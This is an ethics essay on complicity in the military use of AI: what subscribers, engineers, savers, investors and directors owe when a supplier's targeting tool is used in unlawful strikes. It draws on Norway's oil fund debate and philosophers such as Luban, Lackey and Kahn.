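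Most of the public argument was about a different proposal. The fund refuses to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, and the committee would exempt those based in nuclear powers that are allied with Norway and have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Britain and France). Stoltenberg called it a paradox that a NATO member couldn't invest in the companies behind NATO's nuclear deterrent. News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) quotes Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party, who found it meaningless to ban investment in companies that sell Norway defence equipment. A Green politician, Oda Indgaard, called the proposed exemption "completely crazy", and the Liberals called it "enormously problematic". The Norwegian Red Cross thought it sent a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte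 etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026).

The exemption would judge a weapons maker partly by which country it is based in. If Norway applied that idea to AI, supplying the US military could become acceptable almost by definition. Yet Caterpillar is American too, and the Council still objected to what one customer did with its machines. An alliance with the supplier's country is a reason to trust that country's aims in general, but it doesn't show that any particular strike was lawful.

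The proposals now go out for consultation before the government makes its own. To pass its budget, the governing Labour Party depends on parties that oppose the nuclear change. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether a welfare state that relies so heavily on the fund's returns can still keep high ethical standards. Norwegians can at least debate this in public and vote out the people who decide.

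### Who has control

An investor's control over a company often has little to do with how much money they put in. Early backers usually have the most control. They pay the company directly and may get a seat on the board, so they can oppose a military contract before anyone signs it. But some very large backers have no votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, as do the companies that invested $26 billion in November. Their influence comes from Anthropic's dependence on several of them for chips and computing power.

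Large pension funds have votes and can get a meeting with directors, but each usually owns only a small part of the company. In October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, asked Anthropic to delay its stock market launch. He was worried about safety and security, not military use, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). The city's stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, or about 0.003% of the money in the funds, according to *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The stake gave the city almost no power, and the request got attention because of Levine's office. Anthropic went ahead with the launch five weeks later.

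| Investor | Does the company get their money? | Votes | Main way to influence the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early backer with a board seat | Yes | On the board and as a shareholder | Opposing a contract before the company signs it |
| Business partner with non-voting shares | Yes, sometimes billions | None, except where the law requires | Bargaining as a supplier or customer |
| Large pension or sovereign fund | Only when it buys new shares | Yes, but usually a small share of the total | Voting, meeting directors, selling publicly |
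| Index saver | Rarely, and through the fund | The fund manager usually casts them | Changing funds |

Members of a pension scheme have less control than the scheme itself. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans in the United States stand to gain from Anthropic's launch. A teacher in one of these plans may have had to join it to take the job, and can't tell it whether to keep or sell Anthropic. If the plan acts on the teacher's behalf, as Sandbu's account implies, the teacher still hasn't chosen it in any real sense. The trustees have more control, because they choose the investment managers and can tell them how to vote.

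People who save through index funds have a little more freedom, because they can usually move to another fund, and some large managers now let them choose among several voting policies. Switching to a fund with "ethical" or "sustainable" in its name may not help much, though, because many of these funds exclude weapons makers but keep Microsoft and Alphabet among their largest holdings.

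## What obligations follow

An index-fund saver may find that even the "ethical" fund owns Microsoft, and wonder what they are now obliged to do. Their complicity doesn't settle this, because complicity is only pro tanto wrong, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. These include the burden of refusing, the good that the act does and the lack of a better alternative.

In the invented example, an army uses the company's targeting tool to bomb homes without checking who is inside. A hospital and an advertising agency each pay the company $1,000 a month for its general-purpose model. The hospital uses it to translate for refugees whose language no rival model handles well. The agency uses it to write slogans and could switch to a rival in an afternoon. They contribute equally to the company's wrongdoing, but the hospital should keep paying and the agency should probably switch.

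According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, Lepora and Goodin want people to recognise early, while it is still easy to turn back, that they have "a case to answer". Many of those people will have a good answer.

### Staying to limit the harm

Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. They discuss the aid organisations in the Rwandan refugee camps in 1994, where feeding refugees also meant feeding people who had carried out the genocide. An engineer who stays on a military project to limit harmful uses relies on the same argument.

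Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2022) tests it on two lawyers who kept their posts in Nazi Germany. Helmuth James von Moltke worked in military intelligence and tried to make the army obey international law. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the interior ministry's legal specialist on Jews. He helped draft the anti-Jewish Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought to reduce the number of people they covered.

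The political philosopher Hannah Arendt held that people in such posts should resign, because obedience is support and "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". Luban leaned towards this view at first but ended up rejecting it. Both men saved lives, and neither seems to have lost his moral judgment by staying. If staying could be right for them, it can surely be right for someone at an AI company.

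Lösener's career also shows how easily people who stay can overrate the good they do. He said he had talked Himmler into sparing 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, but Himmler may have had other reasons. He assumed that a fanatic would replace him, although his superior was partly on his side and might not have chosen one. His legal battles were also intermittent, so Luban asks what he was doing for the rest of his ten years in the job.

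The same question applies to an engineer on a targeting tool. Suppose she spends a tenth of her time maintaining a check for civilians, which prevents ten wrongful deaths a year, and the rest making the tool faster, which causes 15. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, five fewer people die each year. If a colleague takes over the work on speed but drops the check, ten more people die each year if she leaves. In that case she should stay, but she will still have helped to cause the 15 deaths. Luban similarly says that Lösener contributed both to the persecution and to efforts against it, and that these contributions don't cancel out.

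Luban thinks staying is justified only for people who keep resisting and who have allies and some room for manoeuvre. Many who stay fall into what James Thomson, an official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap". They keep quiet now to save their influence for something more important, and may do so for their whole careers. An engineer could guard against this by writing down, when she decides to stay, what she expects to have changed in six months.

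Alex Turner, who campaigned against the Pentagon deal from inside Google DeepMind, met these conditions for a while. After Google signed the deal without binding limits, he had little influence left, so leaving was reasonable by Luban's standard. A colleague who could still influence the model's safety settings might reasonably have stayed.

*Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a response to Luban, objects that his approach is too individualist and neglects the structure in which people work. This is a serious problem for anyone who stays at an AI company. If the contract lets the government ask for looser safety settings, an engineer can win an argument over those settings and see the result reversed a month later. Changes to the contract or the law matter more than changes that depend on one employee staying.

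### Finding out

People can't weigh their complicity without knowing roughly what they are contributing to. Everyone connected to a supplier has a duty to find out, but it falls most heavily on those with power and access. For a customer or saver, the duty begins with a credible news report, and an evening's reading is usually enough to meet it. Katz thinks that looking at a boycott website isn't too much to ask of a shopper. A director can't wait for news reports, because overseeing contracts is part of the job, and may have to pay for an audit or annoy an important customer to find out.

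Nobody has a duty to discover what they can't. For example, a subscriber could not have learned of the Pentagon's request that OpenAI's models rarely refuse instructions before a lawsuit made it public. Directors have less excuse if they agreed to a contract that keeps them from learning how the army uses the product, because they could have bargained for a right to check.

### Refusing to contribute

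The strictest duty is not to contribute to a wrong knowingly, closely and with the aim of bringing it about. It applies no matter what a person would lose by refusing. An engineer who tunes a targeting tool to hit more family homes because he wants the families dead is not excused by needing his salary to pay the mortgage.

Hardly anyone at an AI company is in that position. An engineer who works on the tool every day but hates the bombing has a strong reason to stop, but not an absolute duty. She needs a serious justification for continuing, such as preventing something worse or supporting children who would otherwise lose their home. For someone whose contribution is also remote, a modest hardship from stopping may be enough to justify continuing.

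### Objecting

Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, describes someone who claims that a colleague plagiarised part of a book. A listener who knows that this is only a rumour seems obliged to say so. In the published version (2020), Lackey compares this duty with charity, which people must practise but not at every opportunity, and argues that the duty to object belongs to communities rather than to individuals. By that reasoning, a laboratory fails in its duty if nobody speaks up about the army's unchecked strikes, but an engineer who stays silent while 600 colleagues sign a letter may have done nothing wrong.

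This is too lenient towards people whose job is to speak up. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* gives the example of a board member who knows that the company is doing serious wrong and says nothing to the other directors, the regulators or the press. On the paper's account, he is complicit because he failed in a duty to speak, even if speaking would have changed nothing. That seems right about a director. It is less convincing about the paper's example of a woman who says nothing when a friend admits to cheating on her spouse. Her silence may be cowardly, but it would be odd to call her an accomplice.

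Anyone who knows about a wrong has a reason to object, and those who also have a role in overseeing it have a firm duty to. The consequences of objecting range from an awkward meeting to dismissal. Lackey argues in *Silence and Objecting* that objecting is a luxury for many people. An engineer whose visa depends on her job can fairly leave it to a colleague with less to lose, as long as someone speaks up.

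### Organising

Kahn (2023) argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that people have a duty to act together against harms that no individual causes alone, such as climate change. The argument is based on which principles people could reasonably reject, given that some will always break the rules.

In one of Kahn's examples, 90 people each release a chemical into a lake. Twenty release chemical A, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. A principle based on Parfit's work would require only the 20 who release A to stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. If one of them kept going, six people would still die, and the other 19 could fairly ask why only they had to make a sacrifice. A principle based on Nefsky's work would require all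 90 to stop, which is safer but restricts far more people than necessary.

Kahn's solution is for people to work together to set up or reform an authority that can assign the restrictions, divide the burdens and enforce the rules. If serious harm is imminent, they should refrain from contributing to it in the meantime, with exceptions for people in need. Kahn leaves open whether the duty to organise falls on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit, those most able to help or everyone. The duty begins with looking into the problem and deciding whether to join a party, press the government or found something new, so it mainly takes time.

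The argument doesn't fit military AI perfectly, because Kahn is concerned with harms for which nobody in particular is responsible, and an unlawful bombing has a principal wrongdoer. But it does fit the millions of customers and savers who together sustain a careless supplier. Employees can also make joining a collective effort less risky by organising without a single leader, so that the employer has nobody obvious to punish. Steinhorn reports that the DeepMind union drive was inspired by Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which was organised this way.

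### Giving up the gains

People who have benefited from a wrong may owe something even if they couldn't have prevented it. One proposed alternative to boycotts, called consumption with relinquishment, is for ethical shoppers, who often can't trace where their goods come from. They buy the ordinary product and give what they save, in money and time, to people better placed to deal with the problem. Suppose a chatbot from a company without a military contract costs $5 a month more than one from a company that has one. A subscriber who stays with the cheaper chatbot saves $60 a year, and could give it to bereaved families or to a group that investigates civilian deaths.

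The proposal suits index savers better than subscribers, because a saver whose fund owns thousands of companies can't investigate them all, while a subscriber knows which company gets the money. But a subscriber usually can't tell whether switching would help anyone, and a donation to a good charity is more likely to help.

Anyone who has gained from a wrong has a duty to give up that gain, but no more. This limit makes the duty easy to accept, but it is too lenient on people who were closely involved in the wrong. An engineer who earned a $20,000 bonus for a tool that killed 50 people in their homes owes more than $20,000, and can't justify continuing the work by promising to donate the next bonus.

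### The duty as a citizen

There is a good case that the main duty is political, and that people have it as citizens rather than as buyers or staff. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, points out that Australians and New Zealanders buy meat much as Americans do, yet their farm animals generally get more humane treatment. He blames the worse treatment in the United States mainly on producers and government policy rather than shoppers. He thinks the remedy in such cases typically requires new political action, not just more people changing what they buy. Similarly, a country could legally require its army to check every target that AI suggested, even if millions of people there kept paying for chatbots.

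A law would bind all eight companies with classified agreements, so none could say that a rival would do the work on worse terms. Citizens are also more directly connected to the army than customers are, because they elect the people who command it, while a subscriber's money supports it only through a company, if at all.

The weakness of this view is that the government is both the regulator and, in the worst cases, the main wrongdoer. Legislatures and courts can restrain it, but only if they know what it is doing. A ChatGPT subscriber in Lagos also can't vote in American elections, though they can ask what their own government buys. Supporters of military AI have political duties too. They want the army to have these tools to protect people, so they have as much reason as anyone to ask for evidence that it checks its targets.

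For subscribers and savers, the political duty is probably the most important, because they can usually do more as voters than by cancelling or selling. Engineers and directors have this duty in addition to their others, and a director can't make up for approving a reckless contract by writing to a senator.

### Is every taxpayer complicit?

The publisher's description of the paperback by Lepora and Goodin (2015) opens with the allegation that "Taxpayers are complicit in the illegal wars waged by their governments". A critic could say that if this is true, nearly everyone is complicit, so accusing a chatbot subscriber of complicity means nothing. Defence takes up about an eighth of American federal spending, so someone who pays $10,000 in federal tax contributes about $1,250 a year to the military, compared with the $240 a subscriber pays an AI company.

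Budolfson makes a similar point about petrol. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and almost everything in the shops arrives in vehicles that run on their products. If any such connection were a strong reason not to buy something, people could hardly buy anything. He quotes Lepora and Goodin's own complaint that the word "complicity", in common use, is little more than "empty name-calling".

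The objection refutes the view that complicity alone settles what someone ought to do, but it doesn't show that all complicity is alike. Taxpayers contribute more than subscribers but have a better excuse, because the law makes them pay and the same taxes fund hospitals. They are more responsible for what they do freely, such as voting for a candidate who promises an unjust war. Budolfson suggests that the reason against an act is stronger when the harm is more essential to it. Bombing isn't essential to a chatbot, but a targeting tool whose users never check the targets it selects is much more closely tied to wrongful deaths.

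### Clean hands

Another critic may say that people who avoid complicity care about their own purity, not the victims. Katz cites the philosopher Kwame Appiah's suggestion that some people want an institution to sell its shares in a wicked company, even if the sale achieves little, because owning them feels like a taint. Arendt knew that her advice to go home was open to this charge, and called it "germ-proof moralism".

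The charge that resigning puts one's own purity first is sometimes fair. If Moltke had resigned to keep his conscience clear, people he saved would probably have died. The charge also applies to a director who resigns in disgust and leaves the seat to someone who will approve anything.

But refusing can also be a way of taking the victims seriously. Katz imagines one of the stabbing victims meeting Bahani, who sold the attacker his knife. Bahani can say that he cared about the victims and opposed the attack, but he still sold the knife. Katz thinks a purchase can show the same disregard for victims, even if they never learn of it. Most of the duties here have little to do with purity. Objecting from inside a company, or bargaining with it through a union, often means staying connected to the wrongdoing. People who want to know whether they are acting for the victims can ask how the act would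 help the victims, and whether a less satisfying one would help more.

### Four people

Suppose four people connected to the invented company have read the reports about the bombed homes. The table shows what each duty would involve for them.

| Duty | Subscriber on a low income | Senior researcher with many job offers | Pension saver | Founding investor with a board seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Read the news reports | Ask managers what the army does with the model | Ask the scheme what it owns | Insist on an audit before renewal |
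| Refuse | Switch if an equal rival costs no more | Decline military work, and leave if objecting fails | Change funds if the scheme offers a good alternative | Vote against renewal without safeguards |
| Object | Optional | Yes, before leaving | Write to the trustees | Yes, on the record |
| Organise | When time allows | Yes, and support junior colleagues | Join other members in pressing the trustees | Win over other directors |
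| Give up gains | Nothing | Any pay linked to the contract | A few dollars a year | Profits from the contract, and probably more |

The subscriber uses the chatbot to apply for jobs and would notice an extra $5 a month. Her contribution is so small that even this cost outweighs it. If a rival were just as good and cost no more, nothing would outweigh her complicity, and she should switch.

The researcher works on the general-purpose model, so her contribution to the bombing is indirect. But she could leave without much hardship, and the company would struggle to replace her. She should object while she still has that leverage, and make clear that she is willing to leave. If the company renews the contract anyway, she would need a good reason to stay, such as medical research that she couldn't do elsewhere.

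Suppose the saver has $100,000 in a pension scheme that holds 4% of its assets in the company and returns 7% a year. If the targeting contract provides 1% of the company's profits, the saver gains about $2.80 a year from it. Leaving the scheme could cost the saver thousands of dollars in employer contributions, which would be far too much to ask. Writing to the trustees takes an hour and might influence how they vote on behalf of thousands of members.

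The investor can't plead ignorance, poverty or lack of influence. If his shares have gained $400 million and 1% of that comes from the contract, he should give up at least $4 million, which should go first to the bombed families. Selling his shares wouldn't be enough, because he would keep the profit and lose his influence over the contract.

He may not have to end the contract, though. If the army is fighting off an invasion, losing the tool might lead to more deaths than the careless strikes do. In that case, he should vote to renew only if officers agree to check who is inside each building. If they refuse, he has to judge whether renewing or ending the contract would lead to more deaths, and he owes the victims' families an explanation of how he decided.
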